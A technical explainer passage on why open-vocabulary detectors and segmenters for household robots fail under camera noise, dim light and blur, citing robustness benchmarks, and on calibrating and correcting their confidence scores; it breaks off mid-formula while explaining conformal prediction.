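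A correct mask of a partly hidden object can still mislead a robot, because the mask covers only the visible part. If a kettle hides the left half of a mug, the centre of the mask is a quarter of the mug's width to the right of the mug's true centre. A gripper that aims there and opens just wide enough for the visible half will hit the mug or the kettle.

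## How camera noise and poor lighting cause errors

Camera noise and poor lighting damage a picture before the vision model runs. In a dim kitchen, each pixel of the camera receives too little light to measure accurately, so the detector has to find a tomato in a picture that may barely show it.

### Counting light

A camera sensor converts light into electrons and counts them at every pixel. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one picture to the next. The electronics add an error of their own when they read out the count. This read noise, $r$, stays about the same in bright and dark scenes. The two errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

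$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N+r^2}}$$

With a read noise of 5 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 for a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons, 9 for one that collects 100, and 1.7 for one that collects 10.

To find an object, a detector has to distinguish the object's pixels from those around them. Suppose a tomato reflects 20% more light than the worktop. In good light, a worktop pixel might collect 10,000 electrons and a tomato pixel 12,000, and the difference is about 13 times its noise. In dim light, the counts might be 10 and 12. The difference is then a quarter of its noise, and the tomato pixel would be darker than the worktop pixel about four times in ten.

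Large objects stay visible in dimmer light than small ones because averaging over many pixels partly cancels the random errors. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If the tomato fills a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, its average brightness differs from that of an equal patch of worktop by more than nine times the remaining noise, even in the dim scene. If it fills only 4 by 4 pixels, the difference is slightly smaller than the noise.

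### More noise or more blur

A camera can compensate for dim light, but each method has a drawback. A higher gain (the ISO setting on a photographer's camera) amplifies the signal and the noise together, so the picture looks bright and grainy. A wider lens opening lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A longer exposure collects more electrons but blurs anything that moves.

Suppose a robot's camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees, and the robot turns at 30 degrees per second. The scene then moves across the picture at 320 pixels per second. In a room where a pixel collects 10 electrons in a hundredth of a second, the robot has these options:

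| Exposure | Electrons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio | Smear while turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 second | 10 | 1.7 | 3 pixels |
| 1/30 second | 33 | 4.4 | 11 pixels |
| 1/10 second | 100 | 8.9 | 32 pixels |

Noise hides small objects at the shortest exposure, while at the longest, the robot's turning smears the image by most of the width of a 40-pixel tomato. A robot that stops turning before it takes the picture can use the long exposure without this smear, although a person or pet walking past will still blur.

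### How much accuracy detectors lose

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) deliberately degraded ordinary test photographs and compared detectors' scores before and after. They tested more than 40 detector versions from six families: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World.

The study concentrated on image degradation from pixelation, turbulence and motion blur. To pixelate a picture, software halves its width and height up to five times, then enlarges it to the original size. After three halvings, a picture 640 pixels wide holds only as much detail as one 80 pixels wide. To simulate turbulence, a trained image generator distorts the picture as rising hot air would.

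Their main measure is relative robustness, the accuracy on degraded images divided by the accuracy on the clean originals:

$$\text{relative robustness} = 1-\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{degraded}}}{A_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{A_{\text{degraded}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

These are AP figures out of 100 on COCO, with relative robustness in brackets. The pixelation figures presumably come from three halvings, the level used in most of the paper's comparisons.

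| Detector | Image encoder | Clean | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-Worldv2-L | YOLOv8 | 45.4 | 10.1 (0.22) | 14.5 (0.32) | 27.4 (0.60) |
| Grounding DINO-T | Swin-T | 48.5 | 29.3 (0.60) | 18.0 (0.37) | 30.9 (0.64) |
| MM-Grounding DINO-B | Swin-B | 52.5 | 35.7 (0.68) | 27.3 (0.52) | 38.2 (0.73) |
| MM-Grounding DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 (0.71) | 28.5 (0.54) | 38.5 (0.73) |
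| GLEE-Lite, joint | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 (0.52) | 14.7 (0.27) | 32.5 (0.59) |
| GLEE-Plus, joint | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 (0.69) | 32.9 (0.54) | 44.1 (0.73) |
| GLEE-Pro, joint | EVA-02 | 62.0 | 52.8 (0.85) | 32.5 (0.52) | 46.3 (0.75) |

("Joint" is the second of GLEE's three training stages, in which the training data included COCO.)

GLEE-Pro scores higher on pixelated images than Grounding DINO does on clean ones. YOLO-World loses more than three quarters of its AP to pixelation, but under motion blur its relative robustness is almost as high as Grounding DINO's. A single ranking of detectors by robustness would not show these differences.

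Relative robustness can also make a poor detector look good. One version of FIBER, fine-tuned to find objects from descriptions, falls from 15.5 to 10.9 AP on COCO under pixelation, a relative robustness of 0.70. The original FIBER falls from 49.5 to 30.8, or 0.62. The original loses a larger share of its accuracy but is still nearly three times as accurate on the pixelated pictures, so a developer should compare AP on degraded pictures as well as relative robustness.

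### Why the image encoder matters most

The three GLEE detectors share a design and training procedure and differ mainly in their image encoder, or backbone. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L raises relative robustness under pixelation from 0.52 to 0.69, and using EVA-02 raises it to 0.85. Detectors that share an encoder but differ in their other parts usually have similar robustness, with Pathak and colleagues counting only three exceptions in 23 cases.

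They suggest that once an encoder is large enough, its depth (the number of processing blocks in a row) matters more than its size. Their paper lists Swin-B with 12 blocks, but the standard Swin-B has 24, the same as Swin-L, and only the small Swin-T has 12. With that correction, the results fit the depth explanation better, since Swin-B does almost as well as Swin-L. They don't prove it, because Swin-B is also three times as large as Swin-T, and doubling the size again to Swin-L may bring little extra benefit.

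The amount of data used to train the whole detector was less strongly correlated with relative robustness on COCO (0.35 to 0.42 across the three degradations) than the detector's size was (0.68 to 0.78). Training still made some difference, since the relative robustness of four versions of GLIP-T with the same encoder ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 under pixelation.

The ratio can be misleading here too. Between GLEE-Plus's first and second training stages, relative robustness under pixelation fell from 0.82 to 0.69, although AP on the pixelated pictures rose from 36.2 to 41.9, because accuracy on clean pictures improved even more. The image encoders also had different training before they were built into detectors, which may explain part of EVA-02's advantage.

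Mentioning the poor image quality in the prompt barely helped. Pathak and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions to mention low resolution, such as changing a city to "a low-resolution cityscape", but GLIP did about as well with the original captions. In another test, replacing specific names with broader ones raised or lowered relative robustness by an average of 0.12 to 0.17, depending on the degradation. They call this small, and the overall average hardly moved, but 0.17 is as large as the gap between ResNet-50 and Swin-L in GLEE under pixelation. A broad name may help with one dataset and harm another, so the prompt can still matter for a particular robot.

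### Damage in the early layers

To see where the damage happens inside the network, Pathak and colleagues compared the features of clean and degraded pictures at several depths, plotting them as points on a two-dimensional map. In the early layers, the degraded pictures formed a group well apart from the clean ones, a separation the researchers call "feature collapse". In the later layers, the two groups overlapped much more.

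Based on the sensor arithmetic, one reason may be that Swin begins by dividing the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. In the dim scene, an average over a patch that small could barely distinguish the tomato from the worktop. Later layers combine information from larger areas, where random errors cancel out. Blur and pixelation first destroy fine edges and texture, which early layers depend on most.

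If the last layers still produce similar features, part of the reason accuracy falls so far may be that many detectors also use features from shallower layers, whose finer grid helps to locate small objects. GLEE-Pro uses only the last layer of its encoder, which might help to explain its strong result under pixelation. But it does no better than GLEE-Plus under turbulence, so this can't explain everything.

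The maps are also a poor guide to accuracy in real photographs. On BDD-100K, a large set of driving pictures, the features of cloudy and overcast scenes stood clearly apart, while those of snow and rain did not. Yet the pictures that looked most "collapsed" on the map were among the easiest for GLIP-T. Before any extra training, it reached an AP of 47.4 on overcast scenes and 41.7 on rainy ones (at an IoU of 0.5). An overcast sky changes the colours and shadows in a picture without hiding the cars, and a map of features can't show whether a change makes objects harder to detect.

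### Small objects in busy pictures

Detectors were much more robust to pixelation on COCO objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of 32 by 32 or less. They were also robust on images with one or two objects, but robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. The amount of overlap between objects made almost no difference.

Objects usually appear smaller in pictures that contain many of them, so the effect of the number of objects may be partly an effect of their size. Differences between COCO categories also suggest that size matters. Parking meters, stop signs and toilets were among the easiest categories to detect in pixelated pictures, and the average size of a category's objects had a correlation of 0.52 with its robustness. A category's frequency in the dataset had almost no correlation with robustness.

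A test set of large, isolated objects can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 small and varied datasets, detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy after four halvings, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO and LVIS. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, compared with 42% in COCO and 58% in LVIS.

A robot can reduce the effect of noise by moving closer to an object, which a detector working from a fixed photograph can't do. If the robot halves its distance to a mug, the mug covers four times as many pixels, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio of an average over the whole mug.

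### Why the benchmarks disagree

YOLO-World does better in two other comparisons. The earlier one, *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024), used COCO-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to COCO pictures at five levels of severity. The AP figures below are for corruptions that resemble camera problems, at the mildest and harshest levels. "Shot noise" imitates the random arrival of light.

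| Corruption | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
| Shot noise | 22.7 → 5.5 | 28.4 → 1.7 | 22.2 → 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 19.4 → 5.5 | 27.9 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 10.6 |
| Low contrast | 21.1 → 2.3 | 29.7 → 1.6 | 23.7 → 11.0 |
| Pixelation | 24.8 → 8.5 | 23.4 → 0.6 | 23.3 → 9.9 |

In Chhipa and colleagues' tables, Grounding DINO is ahead on all 15 corruptions at the harshest level, and OWL-ViT also beats YOLO-World on 11 of them. These results contradict their claim that YOLO-World does best at every severity.

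The starting points in these tables are also doubtful. Chhipa and colleagues took Grounding DINO's clean score of 48.4 from the model's own paper. In their test, the model scored only 26.1 with the mildest change in brightness and 24.9 with the harshest. A slight brightening is unlikely to lower the score by 22 points if a severe one lowers it by only about one more. Grounding DINO would probably have scored not far above 26 on clean pictures in the same set-up. YOLO-World's brightness score falls by 6.5 points between the first and second levels, then by at most 1.6 points at each later level, which suggests that the first level used different settings.

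Feng and colleagues tested the same 15 corruptions and got much higher scores than the 2024 comparison. On COCO, Grounding DINO averaged 32.3 across all corruptions and severities and the large YOLO-World averaged 28.5, compared with 18.5 and 14.6 from the 2024 tables. Because the gap is so large on the same benchmark, I would trust the 2024 comparison for the broad pattern that accuracy falls with severity, but not for how much accuracy any detector loses.

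Feng and colleagues found that YOLO-World kept an average of 62% of its AP on COCO across 15 corruptions, close to Grounding DINO's 67%. It kept more than Grounding DINO on the simpler VOC pictures (74% against 72%) and on the street scenes of Cityscapes (73% against 69%). These averages are compatible with the 22% that Pathak and colleagues measured for pixelation, because pixelation is only one of the 15 corruptions and the averages include mild levels. Under motion blur, Pathak's team found almost the same relative robustness for the two detectors. YOLO-World is mainly vulnerable to lost detail, which an average over many corruptions hides.

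Another reason for the disagreement about model size is that the groups compared different detectors. Feng and colleagues conclude that size has no straightforward relationship with robustness, but they mostly compared close relatives, such as the medium and large YOLO-World. Pathak's team also found almost no difference between those two, at 0.21 and 0.22 under pixelation. They found an overall link between size and robustness across a much wider range of detectors, including small ones with ResNet encoders and large ones with Swin-L or EVA-02. Moving to the next size up of the same detector may therefore improve robustness only a little, while changing to a deeper and stronger image encoder can improve it a lot.

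### Segmentation under noise and blur

SAM 3 has a large modern image encoder, so the detector results suggest that systems built on it should cope fairly well with bad pictures. In *ActiveSAM*, Tran and Shen (2026) tested their SAM 3-based system on pictures with noise, blur, JPEG compression and fog, all at the harshest of five levels. The system gives every pixel a category. It first runs SAM 3 on a small copy of the picture to find which categories are likely to be present, then draws detailed masks only for those.

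ActiveSAM had the highest average score under each of the four corruptions. It led SegEarth-OV3, another system built on SAM 3, by 1.6 to 3.6 points of mean IoU, averaged over six test sets. It also led by 2.1 points, 66.0 to 63.9, on clean pictures from eight test sets, so its lead on corrupted pictures mostly reflects its higher accuracy on clean ones and doesn't show that its extra steps make SAM 3 more robust.

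Tran and Shen report that the scores of systems built on CLIP drop severely under the same corruptions. These systems also start from lower scores, and the best one in the comparison reaches 55.2 on clean pictures. The contrast is plausible, because a system that gets its categories from CLIP depends on fairly coarse features trained to match whole images with captions. But several of the CLIP systems also use other image encoders, so CLIP may not explain all of the loss.

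Performance dropped much less on aerial pictures. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SAM 3 with descriptions chosen to cover each category's varied appearance. Mean IoU averaged 57.3% on eight clean datasets and 54.7% under six families of corruption, or about 95% of the clean score. Aerial segmentation includes large regions such as fields and roofs, which noise should affect less than cutlery on a table. The 54.7% is also an average over corruptions, so it isn't directly comparable with results from a test at the harshest level only.

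A dark picture from a robot's camera could also lower SAM 3's presence score for "tomato" enough to remove even large tomatoes from the output. ActiveSAM has a similar risk because it never produces a mask for a name it filters out at its preview stage. Tran and Shen acknowledge that this filtering can omit small or hidden objects.

### Pictures taken at night

None of the 15 corruptions in COCO-C simulates low light. The one called "brightness" makes pictures lighter, and "contrast" moves all the tones closer together. A programmer could darken a picture by dividing every pixel value, but the result would have much less noise than a real photo taken in dim light. For example, if a pixel collected 10,000 electrons in good light, with noise of about 100, dividing by 100 would give a value of 100 with noise of about 1. A real sensor that collected 100 electrons would have noise of about 11,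 roughly 11 times as much.

Gaussian noise added to a bright picture is also unrealistic because it is equally strong everywhere, while real noise varies with the light each pixel received. Cameras also smooth, sharpen and compress their pictures before a detector gets them, which turns the noise of single pixels into blotches that the added noise lacks.

Photographs taken at night avoid these problems. Feng and colleagues tested detectors on more than 26,000 driving pictures from clear nights and compared the results with those from clear days. The test covered seven categories, including cars, people and bicycles. The table gives AP out of 100 at an IoU of 0.5.

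| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Share kept at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 38.9 | 29.7 | 76% |
| YOLO-World, large | 36.3 | 30.1 | 83% |
| GLIP-T (C) | 33.2 | 25.5 | 77% |
| OV-DINO (B) | 29.2 | 21.3 | 73% |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on clear days | 70.8 | 56.6 | 80% |

These detectors lose between a sixth and just over a quarter of their accuracy at night. YOLO-World loses the least of the four without fine-tuning, although it did worst in the pixelation test. On rainy nights, Grounding DINO's AP falls to 13.8 and YOLO-World's to 13.6, but the rainy pictures include computer-generated rain, so this is weaker evidence about real cameras.

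The day and night pictures show different streets, so darkness may not account for all of the difference. Traffic is usually lighter at night, which should make detection easier. The night scores could also be too high, because annotators can't mark a cyclist who is invisible in the picture. A detector that misses this cyclist loses no points, even though a car relying on it could hit him. Streets are also lit by headlamps and street lights, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors work in a bedroom with the curtains closed.

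Tests with artificial corruption may also lead developers to expect more trouble from bad weather than real photographs cause. Chhipa and colleagues measured an AP of 37.9 for YOLO-World on photographs of weather scenes collected from the web, close to its 39.3 on ordinary COCO pictures. Even the mildest artificial snow lowered its AP to 25.2. The comparison is imperfect because the web photographs show different objects, and people tend to publish pictures in which the subject is easy to see.

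A direct test for household robots would be to photograph the same objects at several light levels, gains and exposure times, then run the same detector on every picture. This would separate the effect of darkness from the effect of differences in the scene, and show whether noise or motion blur causes more errors in a given room. The corruption benchmarks can't be used to compare noise with blur in this way because their severity levels are arbitrary, so "level 3" noise and "level 3" blur don't correspond to the same amount of light.

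### Which errors become more common

Missed detections probably increase most, especially for small objects. Pathak and colleagues describe small objects disappearing from the output as pixelation gets worse, and the results by object size fit this. They also show a detector replacing several boxes with one large box around a group. This means the detector has missed each individual object and placed a box badly, and a robot could not use that box to pick up one mug.

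In the examples, detectors also assign wrong categories more often as the picture gets worse. We would expect this if fine detail disappears first. A tomato and an apple, for instance, have nearly the same outline and differ mainly in the stalk and surface, so a detector may still find a round red object when the detail needed to tell which one it is has gone.

The paper doesn't count the errors by type, and AP can't separate them. The fall from 48.5 to 29.3 could come from missed objects, wrong categories, misplaced boxes or false boxes with high scores. Sorting the errors with TIDE on clean and degraded copies of the same pictures would show which types cause the fall under artificial corruption.

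The tests provide the least evidence about hallucinated objects, because Chhipa and colleagues prompted each detector only with the names of objects in the picture, so it could not report an absent one. Noise could reduce hallucinations by making everything in the picture look less like an object, or increase them by creating patterns that resemble objects. The background false positive rate on degraded pictures would show which effect is stronger. At a fixed confidence threshold, the number of hallucinations also depends on whether the detector's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

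### Repairing the detector

Pathak and colleagues used their findings to design a small addition to an existing detector, whose original network stays frozen. At each layer of the image encoder, the first part, TK0, adds a grid of 32 by 32 trainable vectors, stretched to fit that layer's features, so that training can correct the features most affected by noise. The second part, NN, is an attention layer that lets features from different depths exchange information.

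GLIP-T was trained on BDD-100K and then tested on other driving datasets. DAWN contains images of real bad weather, Foggy Cityscapes has artificial fog, and Virtual KITTI 2 is entirely computer-generated. The BDD-100K column uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the others use the standard average over ten IoU thresholds.

| Version of GLIP-T | Trained parameters | BDD-100K | DAWN | Foggy Cityscapes | Virtual KITTI 2 | COCO |
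|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.4 | 33.8 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 46.6 |
| Whole network retrained | 231.8 million | 66.4 | 36.0 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 3.0 |
| TK0 only | 1.6 million | 45.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 43.2 |
| NN and TK0 | 2.4 million | 55.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 33.4 |

The combined method trains about 1% as many parameters as full retraining, but matches it on DAWN and beats it in artificial fog. On the everyday objects in COCO, it lowers AP by 13.2 points, whereas full retraining lowers AP from 46.6 to 3.0. The smaller loss is still too much for a household robot, which would become worse at finding ordinary things in good light.

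Much of the improvement may have little to do with noise. GLIP-T learned from BDD-100K what cars, riders and traffic signs look like from the road, which helps in any weather. On DAWN's separate sets for fog, rain and snow, the combined method gains only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and in sandstorms it loses 0.3. Similarly, in Feng's night results, fine-tuning Grounding DINO on clear daytime pictures alone raised its score from 29.7 to 56.6.

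Pathak's team concede that a fine-tuned detector might do better because it was trained on similar pictures, not because it is robust to noise. That would still be useful to a developer who knows where the robot will work. A better experiment for a household robot would be to train the added parts on pictures from its own rooms, then compare the detector's results on well-lit and dim pictures of the same objects.

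### Brightening, denoising and camera settings

The detector comparisons above don't test whether cleaning up the image or changing the camera's settings helps, but the sensor formula shows what each step can recover.

Brightening a finished picture multiplies the signal and the noise equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. It may still help a detector trained mostly on normally exposed photographs, because it returns the tones to the range in the training data. Raising the gain inside the camera is usually better, because a finished picture typically stores each colour in 256 steps, and a dark object may occupy only five or ten of them. Software can spread those steps apart but can't restore the differences that the camera rounded away.

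Denoising can improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but it loses detail. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours triples the ratio, raising 1.7 to 5.1. It also blurs everything smaller than the averaging window, so a fork may vanish along with the noise. Denoising networks are designed to keep edges while smoothing the rest, but they can misidentify which faint marks are edges.

A robot that can hold still has better options. Averaging nine short exposures also gives a ratio of 5.1, without losing detail, as long as nothing moves between them. One exposure nine times as long gives 8.4, because the camera adds read noise once instead of nine times:

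$$\frac{90}{\sqrt{90+9\times 5^2}} = 5.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{90}{\sqrt{90+5^2}} = 8.4$$

A lamp can reduce noise without adding blur. If it makes the scene ten times as bright, each pixel collects 100 electrons instead of 10 in the same hundredth of a second, and the smear stays at 3 pixels. A lamp mounted next to the camera can cause glare on glass and metal, so switching on the room light would often be better.

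## Whether confidence scores reveal errors

If a model's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did, the confidence threshold would remove many of the extra errors caused by poor lighting. This requires a score of 0.7 to mean about the same thing in every picture, but scores change with the size of the object, the wording of the prompt and any later tuning of the model.

### What each score measures

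CLIP's softmax splits 100% among the names on the list, so "apple" scored over 99% on a picture of a tomato when "tomato" was missing from the list. An open-vocabulary detector usually scores each phrase separately with a sigmoid, as SigLIP does. These scores can all be low at once, so they are a better starting point for judging whether the object is there at all. Segment Anything predicts the IoU between its mask and a perfect outline. This prediction doesn't depend on the label, so the neat outline of the golden retriever in the "tractor" box could score close to 1.

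Sigmoid scores, such as SigLIP's, may be harder to correct. Tang and Jacob report that multiplying all similarities by one constant brings CLIP's confidence closer to its accuracy, but works less well for SigLIP. The evidence is weak because it comes from a small posture test in which SigLIP did little better than chance.

Scores from different detectors don't share a scale. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, the thresholds that worked best on LVIS were 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World, whereas SAM 3 normally runs at 0.5. A developer who replaces SAM 3 with either of the other two and keeps the 0.5 threshold could therefore lose most of the correct detections.

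### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

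$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose CLIP names 100 objects. The upper bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 45 (75%) are right. The lower bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. CLIP is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one.

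A low ECE doesn't mean the scores reveal which answers are wrong. If CLIP gave each of 100 answers a confidence of 0.71, and 71 were right, the ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate the 29 wrong answers from the rest.

To measure a detector's calibration, researchers sort its boxes into bins by confidence and compare confidence with precision in each bin, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes. An object without a box has no confidence score, so a detector can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still miss half the mugs in a kitchen.

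### Why adapting CLIP makes it overconfident

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured calibration on four variants of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. One variant contains photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, one contains newly collected photographs, one contains artistic renderings, and one contains sketches. They tested a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, both unmodified and with five test-time adaptation methods, which adjust a model to the unlabelled pictures it processes in use. TPT tunes the prompt for each picture, TPS and DPE move the vectors that represent the category names, TDA stores features from earlier pictures, and DLAE adjusts the scores.

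The table gives averages over the four variants. The last column shows the ECE after a correction called ZAEC.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 5.0% | not applied |
| TDA | 58.5% | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| TPT | 59.8% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| TPS | 63.2% | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| DPE | 63.9% | 22.4% | 6.7% |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 21.5% | 6.7% |

Every method raises accuracy and at least doubles the calibration error (ECE). TPS gains six points of accuracy, but its ECE is more than five times that of the original model. TPS also worsens calibration beyond the unusual pictures, raising the average ECE from 4.3% to 24.3% on ordinary ImageNet and ten other datasets. The worst case is a set of satellite images on which TPS is right 45% of the time and has an ECE of 49%. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence there is about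 94%.

This is because these methods have no labels to learn from. TPT and TPS search for changes that lower the entropy of the model's predictions, which means the probability is spread less evenly over the names. A change can do this by correcting a mistake or by moving more probability to the name that already had the most. TDA uses its own earlier confident predictions as labels, so a mistake can reinforce itself.

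To isolate this effect, Jiang's team took the hardest photographs and kept only those for which adaptation left the model's top label unchanged. With TPS, these were 66% of the photographs. The model's average confidence on them rose by 30 percentage points, and its ECE rose by 20.

ZAEC uses the original CLIP model to set how uncertain the adapted model should be. It runs both models on each picture and compares their entropies. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, ZAEC divides the adapted model's scores, before the softmax, by a temperature above 1, chosen so that the entropy matches the original model's. Suppose the original model gives "apple" 70% and "tomato" 30%, and the adapted one gives "apple" 10% and "tomato" 90%. A temperature of about 2.6 changes the adapted model's probabilities to 30% for "apple" and 70% for "tomato", which keeps "tomato" as the answer and restores the original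 entropy.

The order of the names never changes, so accuracy stays the same. But the method works only as well as the original model is calibrated. On Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs, the original CLIP is underconfident. Adaptation with DPE happens to correct this, lowering the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, but ZAEC then raises it back to 5.4%.

Fine-tuning on labelled pictures can also spoil calibration. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, followed one method through its training on car models. Accuracy on the trained models levelled off, but the scores kept moving away from those of the original CLIP, and the ECE rose. On car models left out of training, accuracy eventually fell as well. Their remedy multiplies a picture's scores by

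$$\gamma = \alpha e^{-kz}$$

where $z$ is the average distance between the new scores and the original ones, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are fixed constants. The further fine-tuning has moved the scores for a picture, the more the formula reduces the confidence. A developer who adapts CLIP to a new home should therefore keep a copy of the original model, since both corrections need it.

All these tests gave CLIP a list that contained the right name, so the ECE of 5% doesn't measure how confident CLIP would be if that name were missing.

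### Detectors: size and wording change the score

Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three detectors on eight COCO categories, with 80 images for each. Average confidence rose steeply with the size of the object:

| Detector | Small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels) | Large objects (at least 96 × 96 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 |
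| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 |

Some of this drop in confidence is justified, because small objects are harder to identify, but the scores fell further than accuracy did. In a sample of 56,630 boxes, confidence was too low for objects of every size, by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.10 for small objects and 0.11 for large ones, probably because those averages count every confidence bin equally, while ECE gives most weight to the low-confidence bins, which hold the most boxes.

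With a single threshold of 0.3, the tested detector would therefore find more than 70% of the large objects but fewer than 30% of the small ones. To find half of each, it would need thresholds of 0.476 for large objects and 0.129 for small ones.

Soon and Hsieh explain the effect of size by the averaging of features inside a region. A small region has fewer pixels to average, so noise turns its vector further from the right direction and lowers its similarity to the text. For a region of $a$ pixels, they estimate the expected score as

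$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \cos\theta\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{2a}\right)$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the similarity without noise and $\kappa$ depends on the noise. This predicts a steep rise among small objects that soon levels off. Grounding DINO's average instead rose by 0.14 from small to medium objects and by 0.20 from medium to large. The detector's sigmoid could distort the curve, but noise is probably only part of the explanation. They also call the bias an inevitable result of CLIP's training, which can't be the whole story for Grounding DINO, because that detector wasn't built on CLIP.

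Vague prompts also lower the score. For the same large objects in the same boxes, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.40 with an exact name such as "a dog" to 0.19 with "an object". A large dog prompted as "an object" thus scores about as much as a small, distant dog prompted by name. Confidence also varies between equivalent wordings. Across the phrasings that Thakur and Singhal tried on COCO, the variance of Grounding DINO's confidence was about 0.017, a standard deviation of roughly 0.13.

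Soon and Hsieh propose raising the scores of small boxes with the formula $s^{1/T}$, where $T$ is 1.28 for small objects and 1 for large ones. For example, this raises a small mug's score from 0.10 to 0.17. The correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047. In 79 cases with both large and small objects, the ten highest-scoring boxes included 42% of the small objects, up from 35% before the correction. However, average precision (AP) over all the boxes fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction also raised the scores of small false boxes.

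### Present and absent objects need separate tests

The finding that detectors are underconfident seems to contradict the many confident boxes that Ruis and colleagues found for absent objects. The results probably differ because Soon and Hsieh appear to have prompted only for categories that were in the image. When the object is absent, every box is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

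A detector can't be calibrated once for every use, because the probability that a box with a given score is right depends on how often the robot looks for things that aren't there. Suppose that boxes scoring about 0.4 are right 60% of the time in rooms that contain the object. If the robot spends most of its search in other rooms, and three quarters of its 0.4 boxes come from there, all of those are wrong and only 15% of its 0.4 boxes are right overall. The score is then too low for rooms that contain the object and too high for the whole search.

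On the street scenes of Cityscapes, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.063 for Grounding DINO, 0.055 for YOLO-World and 0.015 for OWL-ViT. Three detectors with fixed categories ranged from 0.019 to 0.085, so accepting free text doesn't seem to make calibration worse by itself. OWL-ViT's low ECE doesn't prove that its confident boxes are reliable, because a detector can also lower its ECE by returning thousands of wrong boxes with scores near zero, which count as well calibrated.

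The same study corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which uses labelled pictures to fit a rising curve from each score to the share of boxes that were right. If 55% of the boxes scoring 0.3 were right, their new score is 0.55. The correction lowered the ECE to 0.003 or less for all three open-vocabulary detectors.

Such a correction makes the threshold easier to choose. If $p$ is the real probability that a box is right, and $m$ and $f$ are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the robot should accept the box when

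$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for accepting a detection is a calibrated score of 0.75. But calibrating scores with a rising curve doesn't change their order, so it doesn't make wrong boxes easier to tell from correct ones.

Recalibration can't rank a detector's boxes better, because that takes new information. Hong, Kim and Lee (2026) observe in *ProCal* that a score from a CLIP-type model barely reflects whether a box fits its object, so a box on half a mug, or on the background, can outrank a good one. Their method adds two scores to each proposed box, one for how well it captures an object and one for how much it resembles background. The resulting improvement in ranking raised one detector's AP on rare LVIS categories by a modest 2.5 points without retraining.

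### Returning several names

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs the model's scores and labelled images that the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled pictures from a kitchen. For each one, the developer subtracts CLIP's probability for the right name from 1, so a higher result means a worse prediction. The developer then sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that result is 0.94, the set for a new picture includes every name with a probability of at least 0.06. If CLIP gives "tomato" 60%, "apple" 30%, "pepper" 7% and "ball" 3%, the set is tomato, apple and pepper.

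The guarantee comes from counting. If the new picture is the same kind of picture as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right name is in the set. In general, with $N$ labelled pictures and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat{s}$ is the result in place $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and

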